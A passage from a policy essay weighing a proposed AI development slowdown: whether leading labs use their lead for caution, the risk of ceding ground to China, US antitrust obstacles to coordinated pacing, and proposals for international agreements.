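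### Do leaders slow down when they can?

The buffer helps only if the leader uses it for caution, and leaders have often preferred to keep going. The US began its atomic bomb project because it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the US lead was far larger than anyone had assumed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving the project on grounds of conscience, and the US continued, testing its first bomb in July 1945.

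AI companies have a more mixed record. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI spent about half a year testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, also in March 2023, when no competitor had a model as good. Two years later OpenAI had several close rivals, and the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test its newest models. Companies seem to take more care when they are comfortably ahead. This supports the idea of a buffer, but it also suggests that competition between American companies uses up the buffer whether or not China is close behind.

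Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos Preview protected the public but did not slow the research loop, because its own staff were already using the model. OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns and released a newer model by November.

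Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown when it was winning and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. That gives Anthropic a motive to call for a slowdown, but it is equally a reason to let the government set the pace, as Amodei asked in November.

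### Does slowing down hand the race to China?

Many people object to the plan for the opposite reason. American companies can slow themselves down, but they have no way to make Chinese companies do the same, and China could use every month of American caution to catch up. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published by the British magazine UnHerd four days after the essay, sided with President Trump, who had written a string of social media posts that week about the importance of winning.

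In his November essay, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei answers that the US has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Parrack makes a fuller case, starting with the time lost by going too fast. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A company that avoids such setbacks by working more steadily may lose no time at all. He also argues that a lead means little if China can steal it overnight, and that American companies are not on course to protect their models from a foreign government. They would use part of a slowdown to fix that.

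Finally, he argues that the US would keep an advantage even if Chinese models were equally good. He puts the American lead in compute at nine to one, so the US could run nine times as many AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the US has nine. If each spent half a unit on research, China would have half a unit left for everything else and the US would have eight and a half, or 17 times as much. The US might therefore survive a miscalculation. But the nine-to-one figure depends on export controls holding, and having more AI workers would help little if the Chinese models were better.

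The objection is strongest when the length of the lead is uncertain. A government that slowed down for eight months because it thought it had an eight-month lead would end up five months behind if the lead was actually three months. It could instead plan on a three-month slowdown and extend it only if new measurements showed a longer lead. That would be more cautious, but three months is only a quarter of the shortest delay Amodei wants.

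### Agreements to slow down, at home and with China

American AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, because US antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict output by agreement, although any of them may slow down alone. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A court would first have to decide whether executives who expressed similar opinions had agreed to anything.

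Good intentions would be a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court held that judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

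A law would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit on pace are not colluding, but it would need an administration that wants it. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Trump had shown no interest and that some people thought he could use antitrust law to stop the companies. They also noted that the industry had not agreed on what a slower pace means. It could mean limits on what models can do, on how much compute goes into research, or on how a company divides its resources between new and existing models. Lifland prefers a cap on research compute to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose capabilities exceed what their safeguards can handle.

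Once a slowdown has used up the lead, any further delay requires an agreement with China. Lifland would seek one sooner. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have the US resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei would instead start with controls on China, then seek agreement as far as verification allows.

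*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest. It proposes that the US and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. The proposal accepts that this gives up America's technological lead and that inspections could leak secrets. Its supporters think the agreement justifies both, which makes sense only to people who share Tegmark's view of where the race ends. The Washington think tank IFP more modestly recommends that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying them, so that an agreement is at least possible later.

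The first reaction from China's foreign ministry was to dismiss the September essay as "fearmongering". But Sheehan and Zhuang found that officials and state media mostly attacked the way Amodei talks about China and said little about pacing itself. Outside government, Chinese technologists and policy experts were more sceptical than opposed, doubting Amodei's motives or whether the plan could work. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in pacing as one response. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

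Engineers share this distrust. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match or surpass his specialist skills within six months to a year. He sees no point in holding back, since other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. Amodei gives a similar reason for refusing to stop while China continues. Liu also wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that everyone should have cheap and open access to it. Evaluators inside American companies might persuade him that those companies had slowed down, but they would not address his worry about the lead itself.
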